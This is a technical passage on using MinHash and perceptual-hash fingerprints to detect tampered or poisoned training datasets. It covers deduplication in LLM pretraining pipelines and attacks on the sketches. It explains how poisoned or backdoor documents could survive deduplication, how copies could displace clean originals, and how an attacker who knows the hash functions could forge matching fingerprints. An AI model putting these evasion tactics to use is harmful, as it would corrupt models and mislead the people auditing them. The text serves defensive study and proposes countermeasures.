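Ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and rotation prevented a match less than 1% of the time for every hash. A hash can therefore handle accidental changes very reliably while offering almost no protection against an informed attacker. The defence compares many slightly noisy versions of the pictures and adjusts each reference picture before publication. It reduced the attackers' success but made some hashes less tolerant of ordinary changes, which prevented a match 23.6% of the time for one hash, up from 0.5%.

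Another of the eight, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test. Its defended figures still look nearly ideal, because no attack or ordinary change made it miss a match, so robustness figures mean little without the rate of false matches.

An attacker who changes an image's hash evades a search for copies of known-bad images. When images are checked against a trusted release, though, a changed hash draws attention to the image, so the attacker needs a poisoned image that keeps the original's hash. Sun and colleagues did not test that kind of attack, so their 98.6% is not the success rate for poisoning a trusted dataset unnoticed.

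### Perceptual hashes inside a MinHash fingerprint

It seems natural to combine the two methods by giving MinHash a perceptual hash of each picture instead of an exact hash. The program would apply an ordinary hash function to each perceptual hash together with the picture's label or caption, then compute the MinHash fingerprint as usual.

MinHash matches only identical elements, whereas a direct comparison of hashes can allow a difference of a few bits. Of the 56,051 duplicate pairs that Kirchhoff and colleagues found with their standard threshold, 44,727 had identical hashes, so an equality test would have missed the other fifth.

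*WasteBench* (2026) checks six collections of waste photos for shared images by looking for identical pHashes. No two pictures from different collections had the same pHash, and the paper concludes that the collections do not overlap. The test does not establish this, because cropped copies would normally have different hashes.

When every bit of a hash has to match, small changes can sharply lower the similarity between two versions of a dataset. If resaving a picture flips each of the 64 bits in its hash with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, only 53% of pictures keep their hash. The Jaccard similarity between the two versions would then be about 36%, far too low to show that the pictures are the same.

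Even a much more stable hash would make small attacks hard to detect. If 99% of pictures keep their hash, the similarity is about 98%, and a 400-value fingerprint has about eight mismatches before any tampering. Replacing 0.375% of the pictures adds only about three more, and the number of harmless mismatches already varies by about that much. An exact fingerprint would detect the same replacement 95% of the time if the rest of the copy were unchanged.

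A perceptual fingerprint is more useful alongside an exact one. If the exact fingerprints barely match but the perceptual ones mostly do, someone has probably resized or re-encoded the whole dataset. If both match poorly, many of the pictures are different or missing. Even in the first case, the data could still be poisoned, because someone could have made small malicious changes along with the conversion. To rule them out, a user can identify the conversion, repeat it on a trusted copy with the same software and settings, and compare exact hashes of the results with those of the changed files.

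## Text corpora and near-duplicate documents

MinHash can recognise altered copies of documents, much as perceptual hashing does for pictures. Developers of language models have long given each document a MinHash signature and deleted documents that nearly match another. If they kept the signatures, they could also identify documents edited between two versions of a corpus. A fingerprint of exact item hashes can't show this, because it treats an edited document as a new one. Deduplication defends against poisoning only if the poisoned documents resemble one another.

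### From documents to duplicate clusters

Web crawls contain many near-copies because websites mirror each other and reuse templates. Removing them tends to improve the resulting model. But a corpus of a billion documents has about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how they avoided this for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from the Common Crawl web archive:

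1. The program collects a document's shingles, here five words long. A 500-word document has 496 of them.
2. It runs MinHash on the shingles with 112 hash functions, which gives the document a signature of 112 values.
3. It divides the signature into 14 bands of 8 values each.
4. It looks for documents that have the same 8 values in at least one band and treats them as duplicates.
5. It joins the matching pairs into clusters and keeps one randomly chosen document from each.

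A cluster can include documents that don't match each other directly. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and C share no band.

### How similar two documents must be

Two documents with similarity s agree on any one value with probability s, so they agree on all r values of a band with probability s^r. The chance that they differ in every one of b bands is (1 − s^r)^b. The remaining probability is the chance of a match:

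probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb uses b = 14 bands of r = 8 hashes each. If two documents are 75% similar, a given band matches with probability 0.75^8, or about 10%. The chance that none of the 14 bands matches is 0.9^14, or 23%, so the program catches 77% of such pairs.

Adding bands catches more pairs, while making each band longer catches fewer. Doing both makes the cut-off sharper. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 450 bands of 20, a setting it took from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). The table compares this setting with FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 and the 26 bands of 11 in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

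| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 98.8% | 99.1% | Practically 100% |

The sharpest setting needs 9,000 hash functions, about 80 times as many as FineWeb uses. Penedo and colleagues accepted more uncertainty near the threshold to save computing time and storage.

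### Current pipelines and how much they remove

The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 crawls between 2013 and 2024. Filters for length, language and quality left 38.7 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced these to 12.7 billion, and MinHash deduplication removed about a quarter of the rest, leaving 9.8 billion. A final step deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes.

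*Olmo 3* uses the bands only to find candidates. It then calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and applies a stricter MinHash setting to larger clusters. It keeps the most recently crawled version from each confirmed group. It runs MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so it never compares near-copies in different parts.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that normally confirms candidate MinHash matches by edit distance, which takes word order into account. When two documents match, the pipeline deletes the one ranked lower for source and quality.

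The share of documents that deduplication removes varies widely between corpora. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that it removed 10.6% of a Somali web corpus. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, it removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. The amount removed also depends on the similarity threshold. *Zyda* (2024) started with 2 trillion tokens and kept 1.5 trillion at a threshold of 80%, but 1.3 trillion at 40%. An unusual removal rate is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless it is compared with an earlier rate for the same source and settings.

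Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first compared documents across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but barely improved the models they trained. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they deleted. They got better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. As a result, the same text can survive once in every snapshot that contains it.

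### Telling edited documents from new ones

Suppose a user has an exact hash and a 112-value signature for every document in two versions of a corpus. The user can find the unchanged documents by comparing exact hashes. For each remaining document in the new version, the user looks for an old one with a similar signature, either at the same web address or by searching the bands. The document is probably an edited copy if there is a match and a new addition if there isn't.

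For example, suppose someone inserts a 20-word sentence into the middle of a 500-word document in which no shingle occurs twice. The insertion breaks the 4 shingles that spanned that point and creates 24 new ones. The old and new versions share 492 of 520 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 94.6%, and about 106 of the 112 values still match. An unrelated document would match on almost none of them.

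The table gives the same calculation for other changes to the document, using FineWeb's settings:

| Change | Similarity | Expected matches out of 112 | Chance that the bands find the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 98% | 110 | Practically 100% |
| 20-word sentence inserted | 95% | 106 | Practically 100% |
| Every tenth word replaced | 34% | 38 | 0.2% |
| Second half rewritten | 33% | 37 | 0.2% |
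| Whole text copied into a 5,000-word page | 10% | 11 | Practically 0% |
| Unrelated text substituted | 0% | 0 | Practically 0% |

If half of a document is new, searching the bands almost always fails to match it to its earlier version, but comparing the full signatures still clearly shows that the two are related. Comparing the signatures of documents at the same web address is therefore more reliable than searching the bands, as long as the page hasn't moved.

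The method also has trouble with short texts. Inserting the same 20-word sentence into the middle of a 50-word comment lowers the similarity to 60%, and the bands would find the pair only 21% of the time. Small edits to longer texts can also go undetected, since replacing one word in the 500-word document leaves all 112 values unchanged about 10% of the time. One word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a user still needs the exact hashes to catch such edits.

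The signature can also help locate the inserted sentence. On average, the new shingles will lower about five of the 112 values, and there is a 99.5% chance that they lower at least one. The user can rehash the new document's shingles to see which of them produced the lower values, without needing the old text.

Web pages change constantly, so most edits found this way would be harmless. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating pages with new user-submitted text as higher risk. With signatures, a user could make this comparison without an archive of the old pages, then look for new shingles that appear on many unrelated websites at once. These might come from a new cookie notice or from an attacker who posted the same comment on all of them.

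The main drawback is storage. At 8 bytes per value, a 112-value signature takes 896 bytes, or about 90 gigabytes for 100 million documents, compared with 3.2 gigabytes for a hash list. Storing one 8-byte key per band takes less space. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Zyphra that does this with 16 bands, using 128 bytes per document. The system keeps the keys from earlier data releases and checks each new release against them.

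But the system doesn't record which document each key came from, so it can show that a new document resembles an older one, but not which one or what changed. Such matches are also common. When Yang and colleagues processed 2.5 billion documents in 100 batches, the share removed per batch rose from about 2% to about 40% because later batches had more earlier text to match.

### Whether deduplication removes poison

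An attacker who gets one text into a corpus 250 times will lose almost every copy to deduplication, and has to vary the text to avoid this. Two documents of equal length need to share about 86% of their shingles to be 75% similar, so the variation doesn't have to be extreme.

Suppose half of each document comes from a common template and the other half is unique. Any two of them are 33% similar, and FineWeb's bands would match a given pair about 0.2% of the time. A set of 250 such documents has about 31,000 pairs, so around 66 should match on average. However, these matches tend to involve the same few documents, so deduplication would remove only about ten of the 250.

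The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments have even less in common with each other. Each consists largely of random tokens, so any two share almost no five-word sequences. MinHash would leave nearly all of them in the corpus, though a filter for badly written text might remove more of them.

Some other experimental poison is much more repetitive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used short dialogues based on 4,000 questions to try to make models prefer certain products and believe false facts. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. At roughly 100 tokens per dialogue, that is about a million dialogues, or 250 per question. Deduplication would have removed most of them unless the answers varied a lot. The experiment shows what happens when the poison reaches the model, but an attacker would need more varied text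 to get the same amount past deduplication.

### What experiments have measured

No published study seems to have planted backdoor documents in a pretraining corpus and measured how many MinHash alone removes, although one may exist. The closest is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of text that opponents of AI generate to disrupt training. It searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for pages from three such sources. Two were crawler traps, which serve endless generated pages to waste a crawler's time. The third, Poison Fountain, is a service that produces code and text with deliberate errors.

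One of the traps, on a blogger's website, reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses. Common Crawl had captured it 179 times but collected only 55 distinct documents. When the researchers ran these through a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 38 (69.1%) survived, and near-duplicate removal was the only step that rejected any. Exact and near-duplicate removal together would therefore have eliminated 141 of the 179 captures.

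The other trap and Poison Fountain generate different text for each address or request, and only 16 of their 525 captures were repeats. Poison Fountain's code survived a reconstructed pipeline for code, which includes near-duplicate removal, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, although about two thirds of the samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors.

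Searching a corpus for known examples of this poison wouldn't work either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 outputs from Poison Fountain and found that each error they confirmed by hand appeared only once. The material that recurred was harmless, such as licence text and real names.

They also tested three published sets of poisoned data, made for a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chat model. In every pipeline, the poisoned versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals. This suggests that existing pipelines, including their deduplication steps, don't distinguish poisoned data from clean data. But none of the sets was designed for pretraining, and these figures don't separate the effect of MinHash from the effects of the other filters.

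*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar result for watermarks, which are harmless texts that data owners can add to a corpus to find out later whether someone trained a model on it. At least one deduplication filter caught the watermarks that repeated a random sequence or a fixed text, but none caught a set of varied documents about an invented subject. The longest phrase those documents shared was five words long and occurred only five times.

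Poison hidden inside ordinary pages can survive deduplication even when its wording never changes. When Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments averaging 37.5 words, a document-level deduplication filter did not change how many survived, because most of each page is unrelated to the comment. Two different 500-word pages that both contain the same 37-word comment share only about 3% of their shingles. The final step in *Olmo 3* deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, so it would also miss a 37-word English comment, which takes up only about 220 bytes.

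A containment test can find passages that Jaccard similarity misses. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that, after near-duplicates were removed, a containment test found that about 6% of a sample of 2,944 documents were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. A containment test for short passages would catch more repeated comments, but it would also flag quotations, legal notices and menus.

### Copies that survive

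Several near-identical poisoned documents can survive if the pipeline removes near-duplicates separately within each part of the corpus. *Olmo 3* uses 32 parts, so an attacker who posts hundreds of slightly different versions of one text could keep up to 32 of them, one in each part. Only one of a set of exact copies would survive, because the pipeline removes those across the whole corpus. An attacker who posts hundreds of versions of each of eight sufficiently different texts could keep about 250 poisoned documents. Nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor works as well with so little variety.

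Some pipelines also give extra weight to text that had many copies. *FineWeb2* (2025) records the number of documents in each cluster and uses it to decide how often to repeat the one it keeps. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) does the same for Portuguese, but limits the weight of very large clusters because they often contain spam. With this weighting, an attacker's extra copies could make a model see the surviving document more often.

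Deduplication can even replace a clean document with a poisoned one. Suppose an attacker republishes a popular 500-word article with one sentence added. The two versions are about 95% similar, so the program will almost certainly put them in the same cluster if it compares them. Which version survives depends on the pipeline:

- *Olmo 3* keeps the latest version, which favours the attacker.
- *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest, so adding a sentence would be enough to win.
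- Penedo and colleagues choose at random, so an attacker with nine copies against one original would succeed 90% of the time.
- Yang and colleagues keep the version from the earliest release, which protects the original if it was there first.

Whether a document stays in the corpus depends on whether a similar one is present. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this weakness to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. An attacker could also use it to remove a text by publishing a copy that is kept instead.

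Developers could reduce this risk by comparing the copies before deleting any. If ten versions of an article agree and an eleventh contains an extra sentence, that sentence is worth checking. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can already keep all the duplicates and label them with their cluster, which would make the comparison possible.

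## An attacker who knows the hash functions

An attacker who knows the hash functions behind a MinHash fingerprint can compute in advance how a change to the data would affect it. The attacker can then choose changes that leave the fingerprint unchanged, or changes that alter it far more than their number would suggest. The error margins calculated so far do not cover changes chosen this way. This is a realistic concern for Datasig because its published example uses the same hash functions for everyone.

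### Why the error margins no longer apply

The margins assume that the datasets exist before someone draws the hash functions at random. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a study of MinHash and related summaries of sets, Ahmadian and Cohen (2024) describe the guarantee as holding for any given set under almost every choice of functions. This does not mean that a given choice of functions works well for every set. If someone chooses the data after the functions are fixed, the probability in the guarantee no longer refers to anything random.

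An attacker who knows the hash functions can tell in advance whether replacing an item will change the fingerprint, while one who picks the new item blindly can't. In the earlier worked example, dataset A contained items 1 to 6 and had the fingerprint (2, 0, 2, 1). Replacing item 6 with item 7 changed the first value to 0 and gave an estimate of 0.75, close to the true similarity of 0.71. Item 9 has the values 6, 3, 6 and 7 under the same four functions, none of them below the existing minima. Replacing item 6 with item 9 would therefore leave the fingerprint unchanged and give an estimate of 1, although the true similarity is still 0.71.

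Any method that reduces large datasets to short summaries must give many different datasets the same summary. A MinHash fingerprint of 400 64-bit values has 25,600 bits, and there are far more possible datasets than strings of that length. A SHA-256 digest has only 256 bits, so it has collisions too, but nobody can feasibly find two datasets with the same digest, whereas finding two with the same MinHash fingerprint is easy. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, point out that locality-sensitive hash functions usually lack this resistance to collisions.

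Building MinHash from a cryptographic hash function, as Datasig does, doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the hash functions. SHA makes it hard to find two items with the same hash value, but the attacker doesn't need to find them. A new item leaves a minimum unchanged if its hash value is larger than that minimum, and this is true of nearly all items.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. Ahmadian and Cohen warn that an optimisation process can end up selecting data on which the estimate is wrong. For example, a team might adjust its cleaning script repeatedly and keep the version whose output best matches a reference fingerprint. The final match would overstate the similarity, because the team used the fingerprint to choose the data.

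### At most 400 items determine the fingerprint

Each value in a fingerprint comes from one item, so at most k items determine all k values. Ahmadian and Cohen note that the common variants of MinHash, including those with a single hash function, depend on a similarly small number of items.

In a dataset of 60,000 items with k = 400, about 399 different items supply the minima on average, because one item occasionally supplies two. Deleting all of the remaining 59,600 or so would leave the fingerprint unchanged.

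Adding an item rarely changes the fingerprint either. As calculated earlier, a random addition to 60,000 items alters a 400-value fingerprint only about 0.7% of the time. The other 99.3% of possible items change none of its minimums, so adding one leaves the next item with the same 99.3% chance of having no effect.

It follows that some datasets of 60,000 items share only 400 items with the MNIST training set but have exactly the same fingerprint. The two datasets together contain 119,600 distinct items, so their true similarity is 400/119,600, or 0.33%, while the estimate is 100%. This result is derived from the algorithm, not from an experiment. Such a match would practically never happen by chance. If someone replaced 59,600 images without regard to the hash functions, the fingerprints would match at only one or two of the 400 positions on average.

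A full match is therefore much weaker evidence that a copy is close to the original when the attacker knows the hash functions. If changes are independent of the functions, 400 matches give 95% confidence that the Jaccard distance is below 0.75%. An attacker who knows the functions can change the rest of the data freely and still get 400 matches, as long as the copy keeps the few hundred items that produced the minima and contains no item that hashes below the minimum for any function. An exact digest would still differ from the original's, because it depends on every item.

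A longer fingerprint helps little against an attacker who knows the hash functions. The fingerprint of 1.2 million values described earlier has a 95% chance of revealing 250 poisoned documents among 100 million if the attacker doesn't know the functions. But only about 1.2% of possible new documents would alter it, so an attacker who knows the functions can choose from the other 98.8%.

The fingerprint depends on nearly every item only if k is several times the number of items. For 60,000 items, k must reach about 660,000 before the expected number of items with no influence on the fingerprint falls to one. At 8 bytes each, those values would take up 5.3 megabytes, compared with 1.9 megabytes for a complete hash list. Even with that many values, about one new item in 60,000 would leave the fingerprint unchanged.

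### Making similar datasets look different

Published experiments have mostly examined the opposite error, in which two similar sets appear to have little in common. *The Case of Adversarial Inputs for Secure Similarity Approximation Protocols* (Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos, 2019) studies parties who want to compare private data without revealing it. Each party computes a sketch, a short summary such as a fingerprint, and a cryptographic protocol compares the sketches. In one example, one side in a lawsuit searches the other's documents for evidence, and the side hiding an incriminating document wants it to look unlike anything in the search.

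In this threat model, the attacker runs all the software correctly and changes only the data, before computing the sketch, so checking that the software ran properly would not expose the change. The attacker knows the hash functions because both parties must use the same ones.

The tests of the attack used sets of random numbers, with 5,000 trials for each combination of set size and sketch length. The attacker only added elements. In the table, "distance" means 1 − J, and the true distance is averaged over the trials that aimed for an estimate of at least 90%.

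| Hash values in the sketch | Elements in the original set | True distance | Estimated at 90% or more | Success when aiming for exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 27% | All trials | 82% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 16% | All trials | 86% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1.8% | All trials | 94% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.08% | All trials | 99% |

The attacker needs to add at most one element per hash value, so a smaller share of the set has to change when the set is larger. For sets of 10,000 elements and 200 hash values, the attack took about five seconds on average.

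Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos also tried the attack on a real 1,181-word email from the Enron collection, a standard test set for legal document searches. With a sketch of five hash values, adding the words "pursued", "glide", "ralston", "alluring" and "sensor" raised the estimated distance between the old and new versions to 100%, although the true distance was 0.4%.

A serious comparison needs far more than five values, but a longer fingerprint only increases the number of items the attacker must add. By the same reasoning, an attacker could change every value in a 400-value fingerprint by adding 400 chosen images to the 60,000 in the MNIST training set. The estimated similarity would be 0%, while the true similarity would be 99.3%. Adding 400 random images would change only two or three values on average.

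A better hash function would not prevent this attack. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos prove that the attacker's work grows only slightly faster than the size of the set, and the proof assumes perfectly random hash functions. Their experiments used simpler functions, which they suggest may explain why the attack occasionally failed.

### What each error is worth to a poisoner

A false similarity makes different datasets look alike, and a false difference makes similar ones look unrelated. The reference dataset determines which error helps a poisoner.

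| Reference | False similarity | False difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted release | A poisoned copy passes as the original | A nearly identical copy looks like a different dataset |
| Known-bad dataset | A clean dataset looks compromised | A reused bad dataset escapes the search |

Someone who distributes a poisoned copy of a trusted release wants the fingerprints to overstate its similarity to the original. A false difference would draw attention to the copy, but it could be useful for sabotage. If a mirror's clean copies keep appearing unrelated to the release, users may stop trusting the mirror or start ignoring the alarms.

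Trail of Bits hopes that fingerprints will help flag models that learned from compromised datasets. An attacker whose dataset is already on a list of compromised datasets can make it look new by adding a few hundred items, without removing any of the poisoned ones.

Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos left false similarity as an open problem. The derivation above gives an extreme case that anyone with the trusted dataset and the hash functions can produce. *On the Security of the K Minimum Values (KMV) Sketch* (2021) later examined attacks on the variant of MinHash that keeps the k smallest values of one hash function. It reported that an attacker can raise or lower the similarity estimate, and confirmed this on the implementation in Apache DataSketches, a widely available software library. Switching to this variant would make Datasig much faster but would not protect it from adaptive modification.

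Perceptual hashes have the same problem. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites NeuralHash, which Apple developed to find known child abuse images on users' devices. People constructed completely different pictures that NeuralHash identified as similar, which was one reason Apple shelved the system. A poisoner who wants an altered image to pass as the original needs the same kind of error, but has an easier task because the two images can look almost the same.

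### Comparisons that allow for an informed attacker

*Sketching in Adversarial Environments* (Mironov, Naor and Segev, 2008) considered this situation long before anyone proposed fingerprints for training data. In its model, two honest parties each receive a large set, one insertion or deletion at a time, and can store only a short sketch of it. An adversary chooses both sets and knows everything the parties have agreed in public, including any hash functions. Once the sets are complete, the parties exchange messages to compare them.

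When an attacker knows the hash functions, even detecting whether two sets differ becomes much harder. If the functions are random and independent of the data, a one-bit sketch has a 50% chance of showing that two sets differ, and 20 such bits miss a difference about once in a million times. In the adversarial model, Mironov and colleagues prove that the sketch has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of items. A dataset 100 times as large needs a sketch about ten times as long, so no fixed length is enough for every dataset.

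They also give protocols that nearly reach this limit, both for testing whether two sets are equal and for estimating how many items are in only one of them. If Δ is that number and the sizes of the sets are known, it also gives the Jaccard similarity:

J = (|A| + |B| − Δ) / (|A| + |B| + Δ)

Replacing 225 of the 60,000 MNIST images makes Δ = 450, so J is 119,550/120,450, or 99.25%, as before. Estimating J from Δ works well for nearly identical sets, but when the overlap is small, a modest error in Δ causes a large relative error in J. Mironov and colleagues left efficient estimation of Jaccard similarity in their model as an open problem.

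Two features of the model limit how far its results apply to dataset fingerprints. First, the adversary has unlimited computing power, so an ordinary digest doesn't count as a solution. Mironov and colleagues acknowledge that, against a realistic attacker, a collision-resistant hash function tests equality with a very short sketch. Second, their protocols require the parties to make their own random choices and communicate after the data are fixed, which isn't possible with a fingerprint in a published file.

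*Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) began the study of digests that need no such interaction, and showed that they have to rely on some computation being infeasible for the attacker. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2021) constructed one for sets of equal size. It shows whether two sets have fewer than t differences, and remains reliable even if an attacker chooses both sets after seeing the hash function.

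Their method represents each set as a polynomial that equals zero at every item in the set. Dividing one polynomial by the other cancels the items that both sets contain. For the sets {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, everything cancels except

(x − 6) / (x − 7)

The digest contains the polynomial's values at several fixed points. These are enough to reconstruct the remaining fraction when there are few differences, here from three points, but too many differences produce a wrong fraction. The digest therefore also includes a value for checking the result at a point that nobody knows, so an attacker can't design sets that pass the check.

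Detecting whether more than 225 MNIST images have been replaced would take about 451 points. At 32 bytes each, the points would make a digest of roughly 14 kilobytes, about four and a half times as long as Datasig's fingerprint. When replacements are below the threshold, the fraction also reveals the hashes of the changed items, which a MinHash estimate can't do.

However, the digest's length grows with the number of differences it has to tolerate, and Fleischhacker and Simkin prove this is unavoidable. Such a digest suits nearly identical datasets but not two that share half their items. Its hash function also needs a list of public values as long as the largest dataset it can handle, and whoever generates the list must destroy the secret number used to make it. Holmgren and colleagues later achieved shorter digests for comparing strings of bits, using collision-resistant hash functions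 with a special algebraic structure. Their version for ordinary collision-resistant hash functions produces digests about as long as those of earlier methods.

### What an attacker can learn when the functions are secret

Keeping the hash functions secret restores the original guarantee for data chosen without any knowledge of them. But someone has to apply the functions to check a dataset, and each result reveals a little about them.

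Ahmadian and Cohen studied attacks on sketches that estimate the number of distinct items in a set. MinHash can do this because larger sets tend to have smaller minima. Their attacker submits sets to a service and sees only the estimated counts. The number of queries needed is proportional to k if the service uses the standard estimator. In experiments on HyperLogLog, a widely used relative of MinHash, 4k queries were enough to construct sets whose size the service overestimated or underestimated by 40%. The attacker could submit all the queries without waiting for answers.

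A service can make this harder by calculating its answers differently, but only up to a point. Ahmadian and Cohen prove that an attacker who can base each query on earlier replies can defeat a MinHash sketch with about k² queries, however the service computes its answers. For k = 400, this is about 160,000 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024) extend the result to many other sketches in *One Attack to Rule Them All*. It holds even if the service reports only whether the set is small or large.

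The other sketches include the ±1 totals suggested earlier as a compact way to count small changes between releases. Every item contributes to those totals, so they don't depend on a few hundred items as MinHash does. But Cohen and colleagues cite attacks on them. The number of queries these attacks need is proportional to k for the standard estimate and to k² for any other estimate.

These theorems concern counting, and neither paper proves the same bound for similarity, but there is reason to expect something close to it. If a set U contains a reference set R, their Jaccard similarity is |R|/|U|, so anyone who knows |R| can calculate |U| from the similarity. A service that always estimated similarity correctly would therefore also count correctly, which the theorems rule out after enough queries. This argument applies only when R is a sizeable part of U, because otherwise the similarity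 is too small to measure well.

An attacker may need far fewer than k² queries when the fingerprint is used to detect whether a copy has changed. Even if the service reports only whether a copy passes, the attacker can submit another version after a failure. The table shows the effect of retrying for the 60,000 MNIST images and a secret 400-value fingerprint, assuming each version replaces a different random selection of images.

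| Images replaced | Chance that one version passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | Practically 100% |
| 225 | 5% | 64% |
| 450 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

A 95% chance of detection applies to a single attempt, so a service that allows repeated checks needs to limit the number of attempts or use a longer fingerprint.

Keeping the hash functions secret does not fully protect similarity searches either. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, studied searches that use locality-sensitive hashing to find stored strings of bits close to a query. Their attacker doesn't know the functions but uses the search's answers to find a query that lies close to a stored string but returns nothing. If the search normally misses one close match in a million, random guessing would take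 about a million queries to find a miss. The attacker needs far fewer, because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number that guessing would take. The proof requires a stored string that is far from all the others and does not cover MinHash, but it is still a reason for caution when using such a search to look for copies of known-bad items.

### Secret keys and comparison servers

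With a keyed hash function, one secret key can hide all 400 functions. This works best when a single organisation fingerprints its own datasets and later checks them for tampering. An intruder who can alter the stored data but can't read the key has to make changes without knowing how they affect the fingerprint, so the calculated detection probabilities apply.

A secret key is less useful for public releases. A user who downloads a dataset needs the key to compute a fingerprint of the copy, and if every user has the key, an attacker can get it too. If the owner keeps the key secret, only the owner can check a copy, so users have to trust the owner and either send their copies or say where to find them.

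Holmgren and colleagues describe protecting a comparison service by encrypting each digest with a secret key. Outsiders can request digests and comparisons, but they learn only the results of the comparisons. The method assumes that the underlying hash almost never gives a wrong answer. A MinHash fingerprint often misses small changes, so even if encryption hid its values, an attacker could keep trying different changes until the comparison missed one.

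For private data, Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos propose a server that holds the hash functions and helps each user compute an encrypted sketch. The server does not see the data, and the user sees neither the functions nor the finished sketch. This prevents users from testing changes on their own computers but not from querying the server repeatedly, so Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos suggest limiting the rate of requests. The protection ends if the server shares the functions with a user.

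Keeping the data private requires a lot of communication. Sketching a set of 1,000 elements required 13 megabytes. At that rate, the 60,000 MNIST images would require about 800 megabytes. If the 13-megabyte figure covers only one hash function, as the published timings do, the total would be 400 times as much. Once the sketches exist, comparisons are fast, at 30 to 600 per second. A public dataset doesn't need to be hidden from the server, which can download the copy and fingerprint it in the ordinary way.

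A service can also use several independent sets of secret functions. If it uses each set for only one answer, an attacker learns nothing useful for later queries, but 100 queries require 100 fingerprints of the reference dataset. Cohen and colleagues cite methods that instead choose a set at random for each answer or add controlled noise. With these methods, the number of safe queries grows with the square of the number of sets, so 100 sets could support roughly 10,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. At 3.2 kilobytes per fingerprint, 100 fingerprints would take only 320 kilobytes.

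### Drawing the functions after the data are fixed

The dataset can also be fixed before the hash functions are chosen, which removes the need for a lasting secret. The person being checked first publishes an exact digest of the dataset, which commits them to that version. Someone then draws the hash functions at random, and both sides use them to fingerprint their data. The functions can then be public, because any further change to the data would alter the digest.

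Computing a new fingerprint with new hash functions defeats the disguise described earlier. A dataset that shares only 400 of its 60,000 items with the original might match the old fingerprint at all 400 positions, but it would match the new one at only one or two. If an attacker had replaced 450 images, the new fingerprint would reveal the change 99.8% of the time.

Neither side should choose the functions alone. Mironov and colleagues warn that if an adversary chooses the shared randomness, there is usually no guarantee that the comparison works. The functions must also be drawn after every party has committed to its data. Holmgren and colleagues studied digests whose randomness is drawn after both inputs are fixed, and note that the guarantee can fail if an attacker sees one digest before choosing the other input. A publisher who draws random functions for a release and publishes them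 with the fingerprint lets an attacker see both before choosing the modified data.

Each check therefore requires a new fingerprint of the reference dataset, and someone must still have the data to compute it. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos object that recomputing every sketch defeats the purpose of having sketches. The objection is decisive when a user compares a copy with a trusted release, because anyone who has the original can compare hashes of individual items and get an exact answer.

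Drawing the hash functions late makes more sense when two parties hold different datasets and neither wants to hand over a hash list. An auditor with a collection of known-bad data could ask a developer to commit to a training set, then draw the functions and compare the two fingerprints. Because the developer would commit before the functions were drawn, it could not add items chosen to create a false difference. The auditor would still need to confirm that the developer had computed the fingerprint from the committed data. The Jaccard similarity between a small collection and a large training set containing it would also still be close to zero.

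### Pairing the fingerprint with an exact digest

The simplest protection is to check an exact digest first. If a copy's digest matches that of the trusted release, the MinHash fingerprint is unnecessary. Holmgren and colleagues describe collision-resistant hashing as the robust solution for testing equality, since it works even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses the data accordingly.

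When a copy has the wrong digest, 400 matches in its fingerprint don't prove that the change is tiny, because an attacker who knows the hash functions could have replaced almost everything and still produced those matches. A user can reasonably infer a tiny change, perhaps a corrected label, only if the change was accidental. Software that accepts such a copy because its fingerprint is close enough would lose the protection of the digest.

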